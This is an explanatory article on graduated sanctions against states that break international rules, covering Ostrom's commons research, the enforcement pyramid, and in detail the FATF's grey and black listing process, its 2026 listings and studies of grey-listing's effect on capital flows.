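# Graduated sanctions and suspension for states that break technology governance rules

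## What are graduated sanctions against states?

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and grow if a violation continues, repeats or proves serious. Domestic regulators often use them. If a bank fails to check its customers for money laundering, its regulator can warn it, then fine it, then restrict its business and finally withdraw its licence, and courts will enforce the fine if the bank refuses to pay. No one can fine a sovereign state in the same way, because international law binds a state only with its consent and there is no court that every state must obey. The nearest thing to an exception is the European Union, whose members all agreed in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 that their common court could order governments to pay for ignoring its judgments.

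Bodies that set rules for governments have enforced those rules through written questions, public listing, reports to a higher body, and the loss of voting rights or trade. Three of these bodies have decades of experience: the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material is not used in weapons; and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets air safety standards. Their record matters for any duties on artificial intelligence that states may accept, because violations would be hard to observe.

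### Obligations, listings, referrals and suspensions

A state-level obligation is a duty owed by a government rather than a company, but governments can meet some of these duties only by regulating companies and individuals. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) contrasts two treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states run such tests, so a government complies by not testing. The other treaty commits governments to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, but the gas comes from power stations and cars. A government therefore has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, staff an inspectorate and make it work, and it can fail at any of these steps despite sincere effort. Rules on money laundering, air safety and nuclear technology exports also require governments to regulate others. Even rich governments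 fall short on nuclear export controls. Inspectors in Iraq in the early 1990s found that its weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany.

A sanction, in the broad sense used here, is any disadvantage that an organisation or its members impose on a state because it broke a rule. A listing publicly names a state as deficient. It imposes no fine, and most of its effect comes from market enforcement, in which banks, insurers and other firms respond by raising their prices, demanding more paperwork or leaving. A referral hands the case to a body with stronger powers; the best-known example is a report by the IAEA's governing board to the United Nations Security Council. Suspension temporarily removes membership rights, or a benefit such as trade or the recognition of certificates, but unlike expulsion it leaves the state a way back.

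### Ostrom's fifth principle

Penalties that rise with the offence are an old idea, but Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, established it in the study of cooperation. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compared communities that had shared a forest, a pasture or an irrigation system for centuries with others whose shared resource had collapsed. The successful communities had general features in common rather than specific rules, and Ostrom summarised these features as eight design principles: clear boundaries, costs in proportion to benefits, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, graduated sanctions, low-cost ways to settle disputes, a right to organise that outside governments respect, and, for large systems, several layers of organisation.

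Under the fifth principle, other users, or officials accountable to them, penalize rule-breakers according to the "seriousness and context of the offense". In the Japanese villages that Ostrom discusses, mounted patrols guarded the common land. A patrolman who caught an occasional offender could settle the matter quietly by demanding cash and sake. The village kept whatever the offender had cut and held the offender's tools and horses until the offender paid a fine. Fines were higher for more serious offences and for offenders who were reluctant to make amends, and the most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment.

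In the irrigated district of Castellón, in medieval Spain, guards and farmers brought 441 fines in 1443, in a community of roughly 1,000 households. The rules allowed high fines, but the actual fines were a few pennies. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year never appear in the record of fines again. Ostrom estimates that farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, and about 200 thefts were recorded. That is a theft rate of 0.8 per cent, which would rise to only about 3 per cent if the guards missed three thefts in four.

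In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), edited by Ingram and Hong, Ostrom recalls that the low first fines puzzled her after fifteen years of studying the police. The economics of crime holds that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offence, allowing for the chance of escape, and many of these fines were far too small to do so. Her explanation is that the first penalty works mainly by informing offenders that someone was watching, and that the others still trust them and want only a token in return.

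Most people in these communities were willing to obey the rules as long as most others did, because nobody wanted to be the only one complying. A small, visible fine reassures them that the rules are enforced, whereas an ignored offence can lead others to break the rules too. A heavy fine for a single offence during a drought would make someone who normally complies resentful.

Small first penalties also leave room for error, and this can be made exact. In the simplest models of repeated cooperation, players use a "grim trigger": one breach, and everyone stops cooperating for ever. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of such models, sets against this a sanction that depends on the record:

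$$S_t = f\left(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \mathbb{I}(D_k)\right)$$

Here $S_t$ is the penalty at time $t$, the indicator $\mathbb{I}(D_k)$ equals 1 if the player broke the rule in period $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $f$ rises with the total number of breaches. Suppose that inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly finding a compliant state in violation. An arrangement that ends at the first accusation then has a probability of 0.95<sup>20</sup>, about 36 per cent, of surviving twenty years in which nobody cheats. Under the formula, a false accusation leads to one small penalty and cooperation continues. However, the formula only counts breaches, while the monitors in Ostrom's villages also considered how bad each one was and why it happened.

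Ostrom's 2009 chapter reports a review of 33 later studies, of which 24 gave moderate or strong support to the design principles and one strongly rejected them. The studies examined which principles mattered in the cases they covered, but the count records only their overall verdicts, so it is weaker evidence for the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, on its own. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) reports evolutionary simulations in which strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when the population had a spatial structure. This does not refute Ostrom, because resentment is a large part of her case for leniency and simulated players feel none. It does mean that the advantage of starting with small sanctions depends on who is being punished and by whom. Villagers knew each other's circumstances, and an irrigator could watch the neighbour's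 gate while waiting for a turn, but governments rarely know that much about one another.

### The enforcement pyramid

A parallel idea came from the study of business regulation. In *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) picture enforcement as a pyramid. Officials do most of their work at the base, where they try to persuade firms to comply. If persuasion fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, then prosecute, then suspend the firm's licence and, at the top, revoke it. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that firms have mixed motives. Some obey only when it is profitable, many obey because it is the law, and the same manager may act on either motive at different times. Punishing everyone from the start insults firms that would comply willingly and teaches the industry to resist, but relying on persuasion alone lets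 other firms exploit the regulator's leniency.

Of Ayres and Braithwaite's arguments, the one against relying on a single drastic penalty applies most directly to states. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will almost never do it, because the public would not accept it in an ordinary case, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the problem with five offences of increasing gravity and only two available punishments, both of middling severity. The two mildest offences go unpunished because either penalty would look excessive, and the gravest may still be worth committing despite the penalty. Adding milder and harsher penalties closes both gaps. Escalating penalties also discourage delay. A firm that expects to bargain gains by holding out, since at worst it postpones its costs, unless each month of holding out moves it up the pyramid to a harsher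 penalty.

Ayres and Braithwaite did not present their ladder of penalties as universal, and said it might not suit banking. Applying it to states is harder, because the ladder needs a credible penalty at the top. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's online summary of the theory, suggests "networked escalation" for poor countries whose regulators are too weak to confront large corporations. The regulator brings in other actors as it escalates. International bodies do much the same when they rely on banks, airlines or the Security Council. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite 2014) discusses the criticism that some of the theory's claims become false once escalation can end in a violent sanction.

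### Do states need help or punishment?

Scholars disagree about whether treaties need any of this machinery. Chayes and Chayes think that governments seldom break treaties on purpose, because they negotiate them carefully, need not sign what does not suit them, and have bureaucracies that follow rules by habit. In this "managerial" view, most breaches result from ambiguous treaty language, the time that social and economic change takes, or, in many cases, a state's lack of the means to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the duty to report their consumption of the banned chemicals. Most of those that failed to report were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Sanctions against them would have been pointless. Chayes and Chayes consider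 sanctions in general costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, and recommend assistance, openness and better ways to settle disputes.

One of their own examples, however, points towards an early, small response. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles allowed certain radars only on the periphery of each country. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The next radar, near Krasnoyarsk, was about 700 kilometres from the border, and some observers thought that the lack of reaction to the earlier ones had encouraged the Soviet Union to build there. Under a system like that of Ostrom's villagers, the radars at 400 kilometres would already have drawn a small penalty.

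The main reply to the managerial view is that compliance is indeed high, but that this may prove little because states tend to choose treaties they will have little trouble keeping. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts. Orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that those orchestras switched to easier pieces. Among treaties, the SALT II arms agreement of 1979 let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified.

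Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They use a model of tariffs to show why deeper treaties should need longer punishment. In the model, two states would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. Both gain from mutual cuts, but each can temporarily gain more by cheating. If future benefits count for 5 per cent less with each period, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so retaliation must last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

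That result assumes that states are tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument has little force where states merely need to coordinate, as when they agree on a radio frequency. They also concede that some deep arms cuts around 1990 came without enforcement clauses, though they suspect that the collapse of Soviet power explains most of those. Still, their selection argument is strong, and it means that high compliance rates cannot settle the matter for either side. It also implies that a light first penalty can deter a calculating government only if that government expects the later steps to follow. Such a penalty does nothing against a breach that yields its full benefit before the second step. For a state that cannot comply, graduated sanctions are useful for a different reason, since the early steps give others time to find out what is wrong and send help.

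### The three bodies

The Group of Seven, a club of large industrial democracies, founded the FATF at its 1989 summit in Paris. The FATF is not based on a treaty. It has about forty members, mostly large economies, and regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 jurisdictions. The standards set out what governments should require of banks and other businesses, such as identifying customers and reporting suspicious payments. Since 2001 they have also covered terrorist financing. Experts from other countries review each jurisdiction's laws and results in a "mutual evaluation", and a jurisdiction that does poorly can be placed on one of the FATF's two public lists.

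The IAEA began work in Vienna in 1957 and has about 180 member states. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and uses accounting, inspection and monitoring, known as safeguards, to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every treaty member without recognised nuclear weapons to accept these checks. The IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors judges whether a state has failed to comply.

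ICAO grew out of the Chicago Convention, which governments signed in 1944, and became a United Nations agency in Montreal in 1947. Its 193 members include almost every country. It writes standards in areas such as pilot licensing, the airworthiness of aircraft and accident investigation, but leaves licensing pilots and grounding airlines to national authorities. ICAO audits those authorities and can publish a finding that a state's oversight is weak enough to endanger international flights.

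### What triggers a step, who decides, who pays

Regimes of this kind differ most in what triggers each step, who decides on it, and who bears the burden of imposing it. The trigger depends on who a breach harms. In trade, a breach injures exporters, who have reason to complain, so the World Trade Organization (WTO) can rely on one member to bring a claim against another. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that human rights treaties depend on reports, monitoring and individual complaints because nobody abroad suffers a comparable loss when a government mistreats its own citizens. In disarmament, one country's cheating endangers everyone, so inspectors have to check compliance on site. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its routine and special inspections, as the model of this arrangement.

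How sanctions are approved can matter more than how severe they are. Under the WTO's predecessor, the GATT, an accused government could veto both the ruling against it and any retaliation, and members used sanctions only once under the agreement. The WTO reversed the rule in 1995, so that retaliation went ahead unless every member voted against it. After the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, a losing government could again stall the process by filing an appeal that the body could not hear.

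A state that raises tariffs in retaliation makes its own consumers pay more, while all the other members benefit from the offender's better behaviour without sharing the cost. The communities Ostrom studied dealt with the same problem by rewarding those who caught offenders. In Castellón the accuser received a third of each fine, and in the Japanese villages the patrol kept the sake that offenders had to hand over.

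## How does a country get on and off the FATF grey list?

The FATF first published a list of deficient countries in June 2000. It named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including Russia, Israel, the Philippines and offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands, and added eight more in 2001. None of the 23 was an FATF member at the time, and the FATF judged them against 25 criteria of its own. The listing caused a good deal of resentment. The International Monetary Fund, whose own reviews of countries are cooperative, joined the FATF in a shared system of assessments in 2002 only after the FATF agreed not to start another round of listing. The FATF removed the last country, Myanmar, from the list in October 2006.

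The present lists date from 2010 and follow a longer procedure. Before the FATF puts a country on the grey list, outside experts score its system, the country gets time to fix the faults, and its government normally promises to finish the work. The FATF (2022) adopted new rules for its fifth round of evaluations, which began in 2024, and has amended them since, most recently in June 2026. The thresholds and periods given here come from the October 2024 version (FATF, 2024).

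### Two sets of marks

A mutual evaluation takes a year and a half or more. Experts from other governments study the country's laws, visit it to question officials and businesses, and draft a report. The country can contest the draft, and it meets the experts in person at least nine weeks before the Plenary, the meeting of all FATF members held each February, June and October. The Plenary discusses the report for three or four hours, mostly on a short list of disputed issues, and then adopts it. Regional bodies do the same work for countries outside the FATF. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, evaluated Monaco and adopted its report in December 2022.

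The experts rate a country's laws and results separately. For each of the FATF's 40 recommendations, they judge whether the necessary laws and institutions exist and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also give a rating of high, substantial, moderate or low for each of 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and confiscate what they earned. A country can do well on the recommendations and badly on the outcomes, for instance by passing a good confiscation law and never using it.

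The FATF uses the marks to decide how closely to watch the country afterwards. Good marks lead to regular follow-up, in which the country assesses its own progress after three years. Worse marks lead to enhanced follow-up, in which outside experts check the progress. The worst marks lead to review by the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), the FATF committee that manages the lists. Meeting any one condition in a column of this table is enough to place a country in that column.

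| Marks | Enhanced follow-up | ICRG review |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 recommendations | 5 or more partially compliant, or 1 or more non-compliant | 15 or more partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Six core recommendations | 1 or more partially compliant | 3 or more partially compliant or non-compliant |
| 11 immediate outcomes | 6 or more moderate, or 1 or more low | 9 or more moderate or low, with at least 2 low; or 6 or more low |

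The six core recommendations cover criminalising money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorists' assets, checking customers, keeping records, and reporting suspicious transactions.

The ICRG's thresholds for results depend more on how many outcomes a country falls short on than on how badly it fails any one of them. A country with adequate laws stays out of ICRG review if it scores low on five outcomes and substantial on the other six, but goes into review if it scores low on only two and moderate on seven.

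Any delegation can also nominate a country for review if it has direct and specific knowledge of a problem, such as a serious weakening of the country's laws or a persistent refusal to cooperate with foreign investigators. A country also comes under review if it belongs to neither the FATF nor a regional body, or if it does not allow prompt publication of its evaluation. The FATF follows separate steps for members that stay in enhanced follow-up and do not finish their work. It sends a high-level mission to meet ministers, can then issue a formal statement that the member falls short, and can finally consider suspending its membership. It suspended Russia in 2023 for a different reason, the war in Ukraine.

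### A year before anyone is listed

A country under ICRG review normally has a 12-month observation period, during which its evaluation report is public but the country is not yet listed. It works through a "roadmap" of the evaluators' most important recommendations and, at the end of the period, reports to a Joint Group, the ICRG panel for its region. The panel marks each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. It counts only measures in force by the submission deadline, not bills still before parliament.

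If the panel agrees that the country has at least largely completed every action, the country leaves the process without being listed. Otherwise the panel writes a revised roadmap, usually known as the action plan, with a deadline for each item. The FATF asks the government for a "high-level political commitment" to the plan and names the country publicly once the Plenary has adopted the plan.

A government can refuse to make the commitment, but the FATF then issues a harsher statement in which it asks other states to apply extra checks. This takes the country past the grey list towards the black one.

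The interval between a poor report and a listing is longer than the observation period suggests. The four countries that the FATF added in 2026 had their reports adopted 17 to 20 months earlier. A country may have made progress in that time and still be listed. When the FATF listed Kuwait in February 2026, it said the country had made significant progress on the vast majority of its recommended actions, and the remaining plan had three items. Iraq joined the list four months later with nine. Both countries have the same label on the list, so a bank has to read the accompanying statements to tell them apart.

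### Whom the FATF reviews first

Poor marks do not always lead to active review. Since the October 2024 change, the ICRG gives priority to a country with poor marks if it is an FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if it has more than 10 billion US dollars in financial assets. The FATF measures those assets by broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in the economy. Other countries with poor marks go into a "pool", where their regional bodies follow their progress. The ICRG checks the pool every year and can move a country to active review at any time.

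The FATF also has special rules for countries that the United Nations classes as least developed. It said that it would not prioritise one for active review unless it agreed that the country posed a significant risk (FATF, 2024). Those that do enter active review could have two years of observation instead of one. The FATF said the changes would focus the lists on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system, and expected that they could halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the coming round.

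The rules are a little less generous than the announcement. A least developed country with more than 10 billion dollars in assets goes into the pool if the ICRG agrees that it does *not* pose a significant risk. Because the ICRG decides by consensus, a divided committee would seem to leave the country in active review under the rules, whereas under the announcement it would leave the country out.

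It is still unknown whether listings of poor countries will fall by half. The new criteria apply only from the fifth round of evaluations, and all the 2026 additions were based on the fourth. Small economies listed under the old criteria also stay on the list until they complete their action plans.

### What a grey listing asks of other countries

The grey list does not order anyone to restrict transactions. The June version of the FATF's *grey list* (2026) states that the FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence, or extra checks on customers and payments. It also warns against "derisking", in which a bank drops an entire class of customers rather than assess them, and asks countries not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities' work or the money that migrants send home.

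The FATF does ask governments and banks to take its findings into account when they assess risk, and national regulators pass this on. After the October 2026 Plenary, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). This leads to market enforcement of the kind described earlier, and banks can react more strongly than the FATF asks.

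Some governments impose legal restrictions that the FATF has not requested. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which draws heavily on the FATF's, and European banks must apply extra checks to transactions involving those countries. This requirement does not end automatically when the FATF removes a country from the grey list.

### How Monaco got off

Monaco made its political commitment in June 2024, about 18 months after the MONEYVAL report, and went on the grey list the same month. Monaco is rich and has a large banking sector for its size, so its problems did not come from a lack of money. Its plan focused on results. Monaco had to show a better understanding of the risks from money laundering and from income tax fraud committed abroad, ask other countries more often to trace and seize criminal assets, and punish firms that broke the rules. It also had to finish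 staffing its financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, give more resources to prosecutors and investigating judges, and seize more suspected proceeds of crime.

A country on the grey list usually reports on its progress at every second Plenary, or at every one if it has missed the deadlines for most of its plan. After about a year the ICRG can formally find that progress is insufficient. Monaco avoided this finding, and in June 2026 the FATF made an "initial determination" that it had substantially completed its plan. Monaco still had to pass an on-site assessment before it could leave the list (Tanti 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*).

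For the visit, at least five members of the regional panel, who should already know the case, normally spend two days in the country. They meet a minister, officials and private firms to check that the reforms are in place, that the authorities are sustaining them and that the government still supports them. Two days is enough time to confirm that a new unit has staff and that prosecutors are bringing cases, but not to repeat the evaluation. Any weaknesses outside the plan wait for the next full evaluation.

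The FATF removed Monaco from the grey list on 30 October 2026, after 28 months. *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (Brodie, 2026) reports that Monaco was still on the EU's separate list, which only a formal decision by the European Commission can change, and that the FATF expected Monaco to keep working with MONEYVAL to maintain the improvements.

Syria and Yemen show how much can depend on the FATF's on-site visit. Both made their commitments in February 2010, and the FATF concluded in June 2014 that both had completed their plans. Security conditions have kept it from ever sending a team to either country, so twelve years later both remain on the list. Nobody has been able to verify their reforms, and even if the reforms are good, neither government can do much to get off the list.

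### Decision by consensus

If a Joint Group agrees on a proposal, such as an on-site visit or a removal from the list, the FATF's ICRG and Plenary can change it only by consensus. Members who dislike the proposal therefore cannot stop it merely by withholding their agreement, which is similar to the World Trade Organization's rule for retaliation. The FATF's rule also gives considerable weight to the Joint Group, a regional panel whose members have followed the country for years.

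If the panel cannot agree, the question moves up to the ICRG and then to the Plenary, and if there is still no consensus, the country's status stays the same. A divided membership would therefore keep a listed country on the list even if most members thought it had done enough, and would protect a failing country from a harsher finding.

The Plenary must also reach consensus on public statements, including those that make up the black list, so a few determined members could prevent an escalation. This rule gives a listing more authority, because no government represented in the Plenary has formally opposed it. But a government with allies among the members has less reason to fear the next step, which matters for any system where a mild penalty works mainly as a warning of a heavier one.

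### The black list

The black list has contained the same three countries since October 2022: North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. In *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), the FATF asks all states to apply enhanced due diligence to all three and, in the most serious cases, countermeasures. The FATF cannot give orders to a bank, but its members have undertaken to act on these requests, and their own evaluations will assess whether they do.

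Myanmar is subject only to the extra checks, which means that banks elsewhere should look more closely at business with the country and watch for unusual transactions. It went on the black list in October 2022 because it had made too little progress on its action plan, the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle reports. In a notice of May 2026, Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) passed on a warning that the FATF would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by June. The FATF left Myanmar's status unchanged in June and again in October, when it also strengthened its call for action against the fraud and scam operations based there. It had promised only to consider countermeasures, so it did not break its word, but governments watching this may conclude that missing such a deadline has little consequence.

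The FATF asks states to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, meaning the accounts through which banks make cross-border payments for one another. It also asks states to close any branches or subsidiaries of those banks and to limit business with North Korean persons. For Iran, the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) lists measures that include barring Iranian financial institutions from opening branches or offices abroad and barring a state's own institutions from opening them in Iran.

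The FATF also suspended its countermeasures against Iran in 2016, when Iran accepted an action plan, and fully restored them in February 2020, after Iran missed the deadlines. Iran has since joined the UN conventions against organised crime and terrorist financing, which was a central FATF demand. However, the FATF considers Iran's reservations to both treaties too broad, and Iranian law still does not adequately criminalise terrorist financing. The FATF says it will consider suspending the countermeasures again if Iran ratifies and implements the conventions in line with FATF standards.

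### The list in 2026

The grey list changed at each of the year's three Plenaries.

| 2026 Plenary | Added | Removed | On the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
| June | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

The June list had 22 jurisdictions and the FATF removed four in October, leaving 18. Neither FinCEN's notice nor the Finnish regulator's summary, FIN-FSA's *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), mentions any additions that month. The jurisdictions still listed are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen.

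The six countries that left the grey list during the year had been on it for very different lengths of time: Algeria for 20 months, Côte d'Ivoire for two years, Namibia and Monaco for 28 months, Bulgaria for three years and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four. Congo is one of the world's poorest states and has a war in its eastern provinces, but it completed a plan that included new supervisors for whole sectors of the economy and more resources for its financial intelligence unit. Poor countries can evidently get off the list, though poverty may slow them down.

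By June 2026, four of the remaining countries had missed every deadline in their plans, and the FATF did not treat them alike. It noted progress in Cameroon and Haiti and encouraged both to continue. It noted limited progress in South Sudan, listed since 2021, and asked for stronger political commitment. It used its sharpest language for Vietnam, which it "strongly urges" to carry out its plan swiftly. These differences in wording amount to small steps within the grey list, and they let the FATF distinguish a struggling government from one it thinks could move faster.

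Vietnam had made its commitment in June 2023, and its last deadlines expired in May 2025. In June 2026 its plan still had ten items outstanding, from basic matters such as the definition of the money laundering offence to the regulation of virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. A week after that month's Plenary, a deputy prime minister signed a national plan to carry out the government's commitments, as Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d’action contre le blanchiment d’argent* (2026) reported. In July the government revised its rules on how banks verify customers and identify a company's real owners, according to Vietnam News' *Việt Nam introduces special policies to strengthen anti-money laundering framework* (2026).

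At its October Plenary, the FATF expressed significant concern about the pace of Vietnam's reforms and said it would consider unspecified next steps if the country made no tangible improvements by the next meeting, in February 2027. Under FATF rules, a finding of insufficient progress leads to a public statement asking for enhanced due diligence. That statement would put Vietnam on the black list with Myanmar.

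## Does grey-listing change what governments do, and what does it cost?

The prospect of a harsher listing matters to Vietnam mainly because of how foreign banks might respond, since the FATF cannot fine the country or close its banks. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls this response "unofficial market enforcement" and has given the fullest account of how it pushes governments into reform. Researchers broadly agree that listed countries pass laws faster than others, but they disagree about whether banks pull back. Nobody has shown that listing reduces money laundering.

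### How banks pass the pressure on

Banks have little commercial reason to investigate their customers, but regulators require it. In a talk at the Burkle Center of the University of California, Los Angeles, Morse said that fines for weak money laundering controls were nearly 2 billion dollars in 2021. The rules require banks to look harder at riskier customers without saying exactly who those are. Banks therefore score each customer's risk, and one of the main inputs is the country the customer comes from or sends money to. The FATF's list is convenient because the FATF has recognised expertise and the list is easy to use in a scoring model.

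When the FATF lists a country, banks abroad run more checks on payments to and from it, so those payments take longer and cost more. Some foreign banks decide that a small, poor market is no longer worth the trouble and close the accounts they hold for its banks. The local banks feel this early, and although banks seldom ask for more regulation, they want their government to pass whatever laws will get the country off the list. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, notes that a listed government cannot lobby the FATF to make the foreign banks stop, because the FATF never told them to act.

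Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that this works only if the countries the organisation monitors are competing for money from banks and investors, and those banks and investors regard the organisation as a credible judge of government policy.

Her figures for the Philippines suggest that the threat of a harsher listing can matter more than grey-listing itself. Foreign banks' lending to Philippine banks barely changed when the FATF first grey-listed the country, but fell steeply later, when the FATF threatened a harsher listing. The Philippine economy depends on money that workers abroad send home, and the companies that transfer it pressed for reform. Turkey, an FATF member, changed its laws after the FATF also threatened to suspend its membership. Lending to a single country can fall for many reasons, so these cases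 only illustrate the theory.

### Listed countries do pass laws

Morse's strongest evidence concerns laws against financing terrorism. Fewer than ten countries had one in 2001. About 20 countries had what she considers a strong law by 2009, and more than 100 did by about 2015. That rise coincides with the present lists, which began in 2010, but it could also reflect a general trend. She therefore compares listed and unlisted countries over 60 months. By the end, nearly all of the listed countries had a strong law, compared with about a quarter of the unlisted ones.

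In 2009 none of the countries the FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 per cent of those it never listed. The listed countries then overtook the others, including Germany and Brazil, which were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

The list probably contributed to this result, but the result does not show that the banks were responsible. A government on the grey list has already promised to reform, and a ban on terrorist financing is one of the FATF's core requirements, so a country without one would struggle to get off the list. The promise, deadlines and technical help that come with a listing could all speed up legislation even if no bank reacted. Morse's evidence for the banks' role is that the countries where cross-border banking matters most complied fastest, but those countries may also have more capable finance ministries, which would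 produce the same pattern.

### What happens to the money

If the banks do react, less money should flow into listed countries. The two most detailed attempts to measure this are *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), from the International Monetary Fund, and *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank. Kida and Paetzold also summarise earlier work, including Morse's estimate. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) counted payments on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) used annual data on banks' foreign assets and liabilities.

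| Study | Data | Change with listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly number of SWIFT payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| Balakina and colleagues | Annual bank flows, 126 countries (29 listed), 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on inflows; larger outflows |
| Morse | Quarterly bank liabilities, 10 listed countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows about 15% lower |
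| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital flows, 81 mostly emerging economies (28 listed), 2000–2017 | Inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Quarterly bank and capital flows, 86 countries (45 listed), 2000–2024 | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Any such study has to separate the effect of the listing from the country's other problems. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, currency reserves and American interest rates. They used double-selection lasso, a technique that selects the variables that best predict capital flows and those that best predict listing, and controlled for both sets in the final regression. This reduces the risk of leaving out a factor that affects both capital flows and listing.

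Kida and Paetzold estimated the effect over a window from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. The loss of 7.6 per cent of GDP has a margin of error from about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent, and it was spread fairly evenly over direct investment, stocks and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans. This is a very large effect for a notice that imposes no restrictions. Only a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in their data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate is based on few cases, because listings make up about 0.7 per cent of the observations. When they rebalanced the sample to give listings more weight, the estimate was between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent.

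Lagarda and Verastegui used the same technique, and then a more flexible one that allows for complicated relationships between the controls. With the flexible technique, they estimated that listing reduced bank inflows by 1.8 per cent of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 2.3 per cent. They also looked for a sudden break at listing. For each country, they fitted one line to the four quarters before the FATF's publication and another to the four quarters after, then measured the gap between the lines at the publication date. Bank inflows dropped by about 1.2 percentage points of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by about 1.4. To check that the FATF's meeting calendar was not producing the gap, they reassigned the listings 500 times to other FATF meeting dates and found gaps close to zero.

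When a country left the list, it regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this to the cost of rebuilding relationships between banks, which are quicker to end than to restart. If they are right, part of the penalty continues after the government has done what the FATF asked.

They put the total annual cost, including higher outflows, at about 1.1 per cent of GDP. For bank and capital inflows, the annual figures are roughly a quarter to a third of the quarterly ones, which is about what we would expect if the loss lasted one quarter. If inflows stayed down by 2.3 per cent of GDP for four quarters, the loss would be 2.3 per cent of that year's GDP. The true cost therefore depends heavily on how long the fall lasts.

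### Why the estimates differ

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Collin and colleagues measured a share of the number of payments and Morse a share of bank liabilities, so neither figure can be compared directly with a percentage of GDP. But Kida and Paetzold's 7.6 per cent and Lagarda and Verastegui's 1.3 to 2.6 per cent are both shares of quarterly GDP, so the choice of denominator does not explain the gap between them.

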